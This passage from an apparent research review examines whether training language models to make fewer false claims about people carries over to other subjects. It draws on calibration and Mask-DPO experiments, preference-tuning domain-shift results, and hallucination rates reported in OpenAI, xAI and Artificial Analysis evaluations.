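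Researchers could look for a common signal directly with a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. If a probe trained on statements about people were also accurate on statements about medicine, that would suggest the two subjects share a signal. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models' internal representations reflect some awareness of uncertainty, but this awareness could come from a separate signal for each subject. None of the factuality-training studies described here used probes in this way, so their evidence comes from what the models write.

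Band and colleagues ran the broadest test of that kind. They turned TriviaQA questions into requests for a paragraph and had Llama 2 7B write many answers to each. Another language model summarised the answers in one paragraph with statements of confidence. For example, if 90% of the answers named the band Alt-J and 5% named Blur, the summary would express high confidence in Alt-J. They then trained Llama to write such summaries itself.

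In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, a simulated reader used the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to the original question, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. This reward favours stating confidence that matches accuracy. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model's preferred one is right 60% of the time. Stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 = −0.67, while stating 90% gives 0.6 ln 0.9 + 0.4 ln 0.1 = −0.98.

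The main measure was expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If 60 answers with 90% confidence are right 75% of the time, and 40 answers with 50% confidence are right half the time, the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. A model could score zero by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every claim, so Band and colleagues also checked whether the confidence levels varied, and found that they did.

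The trained model was better calibrated than the comparison model trained only for correctness, and at least as accurate. This held on trivia, school science questions, biomedical questions written by experts, and biographies of 500 people, which were scored claim by claim. Humans served as readers only in the trivia test, and language models did the reading or checking in the other tests.

This is good evidence that a learned way of expressing uncertainty can work on subjects and formats that the training did not emphasise. It is weaker evidence of a single internal signal. Trivia questions cover many subjects, so the model could have learned to read several signals, one for each subject. The transfer was also from varied questions to biographies and medicine, so it did not test whether learning to express confidence about people carries over to questions about diseases.

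Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in their labels. After training on general explanations, models were better at distinguishing accurate reasoning steps from inaccurate ones, both in biographies and on FAVA. The comparison was with an untrained model acting as a judge, so some of the improvement may reflect practice at labelling.

Biography training may help less with questions in which the model recognises every name. The circuit that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku stops a refusal when the model recognises a name. A similar mechanism could apply to the names of treaties and companies. But a model may recognise the names of two drugs without knowing how they interact. If biography training mainly strengthens caution about unfamiliar names, it should help more with little-known companies than with well-known drugs, though this prediction hasn't been tested.

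### Whether corrections spread to nearby topics

Gu and colleagues favour the knowledge explanation for their method, Mask-DPO. They picture a model's knowledge as a graph in which every topic is a point, and topics that the model easily confuses lie close together. A false claim occurs when an answer about topic v slips into information about a nearby topic u:

1/D(φ(u), φ(v)) ∝ P(v → u)

φ turns a topic into a list of numbers, D is the distance between two such lists, and P(v → u) is the probability of the slip. For example, the model might give Oskeld a prize that another Danish engineer won. Training on Oskeld makes this slip less likely. Gu and colleagues assume that slips in the opposite direction are about equally likely, so answers about the other engineer should improve too.

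To test this, they divided the training topics into a group near the test topics and a group far from them, and trained a separate model on each. They measured distance using the model's representations of the topics, those of a different model, and a text-comparison model from OpenAI. The scores are again the share of correct sentences according to ANAH-v2.

| How the researchers chose the two groups | Llama-3.1-8B: far / near | InternLM2-7B: far / near |
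|---|---|---|
| by the trained model's own representations | 68.9% / 73.4% | 65.0% / 67.4% |
| by the other model's representations | 69.0% / 69.2% | 64.3% / 65.0% |
| by OpenAI's text-comparison model | 71.3% / 72.2% | 65.6% / 66.8% |
| at random (two groups, neither nearer) | 70.6% / 71.1% | 64.8% / 65.6% |

Distance mattered most when it was measured using the model's own representations. The differences of 4.5 and 2.4 points are several times larger than those between random groups, which supports the idea that some of the gain depends on distance.

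Most of the gain, however, does not depend on how close the topics are. Llama scored 49.2% before training, so even the far group produced a gain of almost 20 points, about four fifths of the gain from the near group. Changes that depend little on the topic, such as a different style or a habit of leaving things out, could account for this. But the far topics came from the same dataset and had the same kinds of question, so they may not have been very far, and the test can't show how much of the gain would carry over from biographies to medicine.

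The results also suggest that the distance between two subjects in a language model is hard to predict without examining the model. OpenAI's model, which compares the meanings of texts, separated the groups only slightly better than chance. Two subjects that seem unrelated to a person could be close together in a particular language model, or the reverse.

In a second test, the researchers examined whether the training changes what the model knows or only how often it gives its better answers. They sampled up to 256 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. If training only makes good answers more frequent, the untrained model should catch up with enough attempts, as earlier researchers found it did in mathematical reasoning.

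| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | One answer | Best of 16 | Best of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 47.8% | 73.4% | 81.0% |
| after Mask-DPO | 70.7% | 89.8% | 94.1% |
| difference in points | 22.9 | 16.4 | 13.1 |

The difference between the trained and untrained models' scores shrank by more than two fifths, although Gu and colleagues say that it does not gradually converge and take this as proof that the training affects the structure of the model's knowledge. However, scores near 100% have less room to differ, and the trained model's error rate fell from 56% to 31% of the untrained model's. Whether the two models are converging therefore depends on whether one compares the difference in their scores or the ratio of their error rates.

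Neither comparison shows that training changed the model's knowledge. ANAH-v2 both chose the best answers and scored them, and Gu and colleagues count sentences without any facts as correct. A trained model that wrote more cautiously but had learned no new facts would keep its advantage over any number of attempts. The untrained model's best answer out of 16 was also slightly better than a single answer from the trained model, so the untrained model could already write answers that accurate.

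The short-answer results from biography-only training also count against the knowledge explanation. KUQA's questions should be as close to the training biographies as a test can be. If the training had improved knowledge related to famous people, the scores should have risen, but they fell.

### How preferences carry over when accuracy is not the goal

Factuality training uses the same algorithms as other preference training, so some of its effects on new subjects may be unrelated to facts. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on one kind of text and tested them on another. They did not measure factual accuracy or repeat any task with the two kinds of text swapped.

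In the summarising task, the training preferences were about summaries of informal Reddit posts, and the new domain was news articles. Each score is the percentage of summaries that the judge, GPT-5-nano, preferred to a reference summary.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| after supervised fine-tuning on Reddit | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
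| then DPO on Reddit preferences | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| then GRPO on Reddit preferences, instead of DPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods such as DPO make a model specialise too much in the training domain, while online methods such as GRPO avoid this. They suggest that DPO keeps reinforcing whatever distinguishes a fixed set of answers, whereas in online training the answers change as the model changes.

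The gap between the Reddit and news scores is not a reliable measure of how much improvement carries over. DPO raised the news score by 22 points beyond fine-tuning, almost three quarters of its gain on Reddit posts, and its final news score was within a point of GRPO's. Its gap is larger because it also did much better on Reddit. On the other model, OLMo-3-7B, the news score was only about a point higher than the Reddit score after the same DPO training. So these results don't show that an online method would make a biography-trained model more accurate about medicine.

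The final scores on two subjects can also be close even when little of the improvement transfers from one to the other. In another task, Llama was trained on preferred answers to engineering questions and then tested on cooking questions. After fine-tuning and DPO, its score rose from 54.6% to 60.7% on engineering but only from 61.4% to 61.5% on cooking, leaving a gap of 0.8 points.

Some of what carried over was writing style. When someone asked whether vegetables under a roasting turkey add flavour, the model wrote at length about dripping fat, smoke and oven fires, as an engineer might. A judge instructed to penalise answers that didn't suit a cooking forum lowered the model's score from 61.5% to 57.6%. This supports the style explanation for preference training in general, although preferences based on a fact-checker's scores may reward style less than those based on readers' votes.

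The most useful finding for factuality training is that preference pairs from the target domain worked better than pairs from another domain. Karouzos and colleagues built artificial pairs in which a larger model's summary was always the preferred one. Training with DPO on pairs from Reddit posts raised the score on news to 62.9%, while pairs from news articles raised it to 78.5%. A tenth of the news pairs was enough to reach 77.1%. But about one in ten of the resulting summaries followed the same template, beginning with "The article discusses".

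If accuracy works the same way, a developer who has trained a model on biographies may gain more from adding a few hundred medical or historical questions than from adding thousands more biographies. Testing this would require only a small change to the existing experiments. One model would train on extra biographies, and another would train on the same number of pairs from a subject the original training left out.

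## Error rates of deployed models on people and on other subjects

The transfer experiments used models with seven or eight billion parameters. Developers of commercial chatbots also publish error rates, usually in a system card, a report on test results that they release with a model. These figures can show whether a model that makes fewer false claims about people than its predecessor also makes fewer about other subjects, but they can't isolate the effect of one kind of training.

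### From o3 to GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports tests of new and older models on biographies from FActScore and on two kinds of LongFact prompt. Concept prompts are about broad ideas and object prompts are about specific things, such as people or places, so only the concept prompts are clearly about subjects other than people.

OpenAI used o3, one of the models in the comparison, as the fact-checker. For each answer, o3 listed the relevant claims, searched the web and marked each claim true, false or unsure. The charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* give the share of claims that were wrong when the model writing the answer could not search the web and when it could. The table compares o3 with gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI describes as o3's successor.

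| | Concepts | Objects | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, without search | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| gpt-5-thinking, without search | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| share of errors removed | 81% | 82% | 85% |
| o3, with search | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking, with search | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| share of errors removed | 84% | 84% | 82% |

For this pair of models, the answer is yes. The newer model made far fewer errors about people than o3, and its error rate on concepts fell by almost the same proportion. The drop in percentage points was larger on biographies (20.5, compared with 4.8 on concepts, both without search) because o3's error rate was four times as high on biographies as on concepts.

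The pattern differs from that of biography-only training, which removed four to six times as large a share of the errors on biographies as on other subjects.

Search alone cut o3's error rate from 24.2% to 5.7% on biographies, but only from 5.9% to 4.5% on concepts. Looking things up would therefore have prevented most of o3's extra errors about people, as one would expect for facts such as birth dates and prizes.

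Small differences between these percentages mean little. OpenAI gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals with them, and a fact-checker that wrongly rejected one true claim in a hundred would produce a 1% error rate even if every claim were true. OpenAI reports no human check of the grading for the three tests in the table. It had people check a different automatic grader, the one it uses on real ChatGPT conversations, and they agreed with it on 75% of claims. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to identify more errors correctly than the people did.

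### Other pairs improved less evenly

OpenAI tested two more pairs of successive models without search.

| | Concepts | Objects | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.3% | 9.6% | 37.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| change in errors | −61% | −81% | −90% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| gpt-5-main | 0.8% | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| change in errors | −11% | +18% | +23% |

The smaller reasoning model improved everywhere, but most on people. The faster model, gpt-5-main, did slightly worse than GPT-4o on biographies and about the same on concepts. So the near-equal gains from o3 to gpt-5-thinking aren't a general rule, even within one generation of one company's models.

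GPT-4o already made slightly fewer errors than gpt-5-thinking on concepts and objects, but more on biographies. Much of the apparent progress from o3 to gpt-5-thinking reversed o3's unusually high error rates, which were four to seven times GPT-4o's on all three tests. Error rates on people and concepts fell together from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, which suggests a shared cause, perhaps a model's tendency to include uncertain details. OpenAI doesn't report how many claims the answers contained, so it is hard to say whether the better models had learned more facts or made fewer claims.

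On real conversations, gpt-5-main made a smaller share of wrong claims than GPT-4o, unlike on biographies without search. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows the share falling from 12.9% for GPT-4o to 9.6% for gpt-5-main, a reduction of 26%. The models could search, so this doesn't contradict the result on biographies without search, but a developer looking only at that result would have concluded that the new model was less accurate. The same chart shows a fall from 12.7% for o3 to 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking, a reduction of 65%, compared with 82% on biographies with search. Correct claims per answer fell only from 7.7 to 7.2, so shorter answers explain little of this improvement.

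Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do* reports an outside test of scientific citations in which GPT-5 without internet access invented or garbled half as many as GPT-4o, but still got 39% wrong. On OpenAI's biographies, GPT-5's error rate was a third lower than GPT-4o's or almost a quarter higher, depending on the version of GPT-5.

### Short questions

The large gains in long answers did not appear on SimpleQA's short questions. Without search, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% correctly and 40% wrongly, compared with 54% and 46% for o3. Wrong answers fell by only 13%, mostly because gpt-5-thinking declined about 5% of the questions, while o3 declined almost none.

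The smaller models show the effect of declining more clearly. Kalai and colleagues point out that gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of SimpleQA questions and got 26% wrong, whereas o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong. The newer model also got slightly fewer right, 22% compared with 24%, yet its error rate on biographies was a tenth of o4-mini's. A model that can't answer more questions correctly than its predecessor can still make fewer errors by leaving out claims it would probably get wrong. This is only a plausible explanation of the biography result, because SimpleQA covers many subjects and doesn't specifically test knowledge about people.

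OpenAI's PersonQA is a set of short questions on publicly available facts about people. In April 2025, OpenAI reported results for o3, o4-mini and the older o1. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the table of results and noted that he could find no further details about the test.

| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |

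On PersonQA, OpenAI's test of questions about people, the newer o3 gave more right answers than o1 but twice as many wrong ones. If the rates of right and wrong answers are both shares of all the questions, o1 declined 37% of them and o3 declined 8%, and o1 was right on 75% of the questions it attempted and o3 on 64%. Whether o3 is more accurate about people than o1 therefore depends on whether declining counts against a model. OpenAI's discussion of hallucinations in the GPT-5 card doesn't include PersonQA, so it gives no figure for the next generation to compare with SimpleQA.

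### A second developer's pair

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbots, also tested an old and a new model on both biographies and general questions. The models were Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1, both answering without extended reasoning but with web search. The biography test had 500 questions, and the other test was a sample of real queries from users seeking information. VentureBeat's *Musk's xAI launches Grok 4.1 with lower hallucination rate on the web* gives the rates:

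| Share of claims with errors | Grok 4 Fast | Grok 4.1 | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 9.89% | 2.97% | 70% |
| Real information-seeking queries | 12.09% | 4.22% | 65% |

Again, the improvement was similar on people and on other subjects. Some of the real queries were presumably about people, which would bring the two figures closer together.

xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) attributes this pair of results to post-training, the stage after the model has learned to predict text, when the company focused on reducing false claims in answers to information-seeking prompts. Such prompts cover far more than biographies. If anything, xAI trained on a broad range of questions and then found that biographies had improved too, as did the research groups that trained on mixed questions.

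### Why equal gains don't demonstrate transfer

Neither company discloses what share of its training prompts concerned people. OpenAI describes the data for GPT-5 only as diverse. It says it trained the models to browse effectively and to make fewer false claims from memory, focusing particularly on complex, open-ended questions. So, as with the research models trained on mixed questions, accuracy on people and accuracy on concepts could have improved separately.

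Other factors could also reduce errors about people and about concepts together, even if training on biographies taught a model nothing useful about concepts. A larger model stores more information about every subject, but OpenAI and xAI don't give the sizes of these models, so we can't adjust for size. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to detect a doubtful claim on any subject. Better use of search helps with any subject that the web covers well.

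An uneven result would be just as hard to interpret. gpt-5-main did worse than GPT-4o on biographies, possibly because OpenAI trained it less on such prompts, because it is a smaller model, or because it writes more detailed biographies. Distinguishing these explanations requires an experiment that changes only the training data.

### Later results for law, medicine and finance

OpenAI's later system cards have moved away from biographies towards the subjects users ask about. In the *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2 that December, OpenAI sorted real conversations into five fields: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. GPT-5.2 Thinking with search had a hallucination rate below 1% in every field. With rates this low, any difference between law and business is too small to be useful.

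Medicine wasn't one of the five. Weights & Biases' *GPT-5 Benchmark Scores* reports a hallucination rate of 1.6% for the earlier GPT-5 with thinking on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. HealthBench's main score covers the quality and safety of an answer as well as its false claims. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 63.3 out of 100 on that measure, practically the same as its predecessor's 64.0.

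For its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026), OpenAI assembled difficult medical, legal and financial prompts into one "high stakes" set. GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims on this set than GPT-5.3 Instant, according to Peters, in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*. The reduction was smaller, 37.3%, on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI reports one combined figure for the three professions and no separate figure for people, so these data can't show whether accuracy about people improved similarly.

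The flagged conversations also favour any new model because they are cases in which older models failed. A replacement that fails equally often, but in different conversations, would look better on them. Zvi makes this point in *GPT 5.5* about the similar test for GPT-5.5, the larger model released in April.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that answers with at least one error became only 3% rarer, because GPT-5.5 makes more claims. Suppose an older model makes ten claims per answer, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If errors are independent, 65% of its answers contain an error (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A newer model with a 7.7% error rate and 13 claims per answer would also have an error in 65% of them. The newer model would score higher on FActScore, but it would be no more likely to give a patient or a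 lawyer an answer that is entirely correct.

### An independent test in six fields

Few independent sources report error rates by field. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built a test to measure them. In *AA-Omniscience*, the company's researchers (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describe 6,000 questions in business, law, health, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and a combined field of science, engineering and mathematics. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models can't search, and their instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

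Jackson and colleagues report accuracy and hallucination separately. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Their hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions to which it gives a wrong answer, instead of a partly correct one or none:

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

Here i is the number of wrong answers, p the number of partly correct ones and a the number of questions the model declined. OpenAI uses "hallucination rate" for a different measure, the share of claims that are false. The table converts the rates into shares of all questions. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates, except for Claude 4.1 Opus. Its figures are calculated from its overall score of 4.8, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

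| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | about 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered the same number of questions correctly, but GPT-5's error rate was ten percentage points higher because it guessed more. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave less than half as many correct answers as either and made the fewest errors. Error rates in everyday use should be much lower, since the researchers kept only questions that were difficult for leading models. They also used GPT-5 to write the questions, which they acknowledge could bias the results.

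Later models also differ in how often they guess. The Decoder reports that Grok 4.20 gave wrong answers to 22% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, a record low hallucination rate at the time. That is about a third of Grok 4's rate, but the figure combines all fields.

No model was the most reliable in every field. Among the 36 tested, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences; GPT-5.1 led in business; and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall. The overall score combines a model's knowledge with how readily it declines to answer, so a model may lead in one field because of its knowledge there, even if it declines equally readily in every field.

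The paper charts the field results with scores rescaled within each field, so the chart shows a model's relative strengths but not how often it is wrong about law or health. The test also has no separate field for people. Comparing a model's wrong and declined answers in each field before and after biography training would show whether it had only become more cautious or had also lost correct answers.
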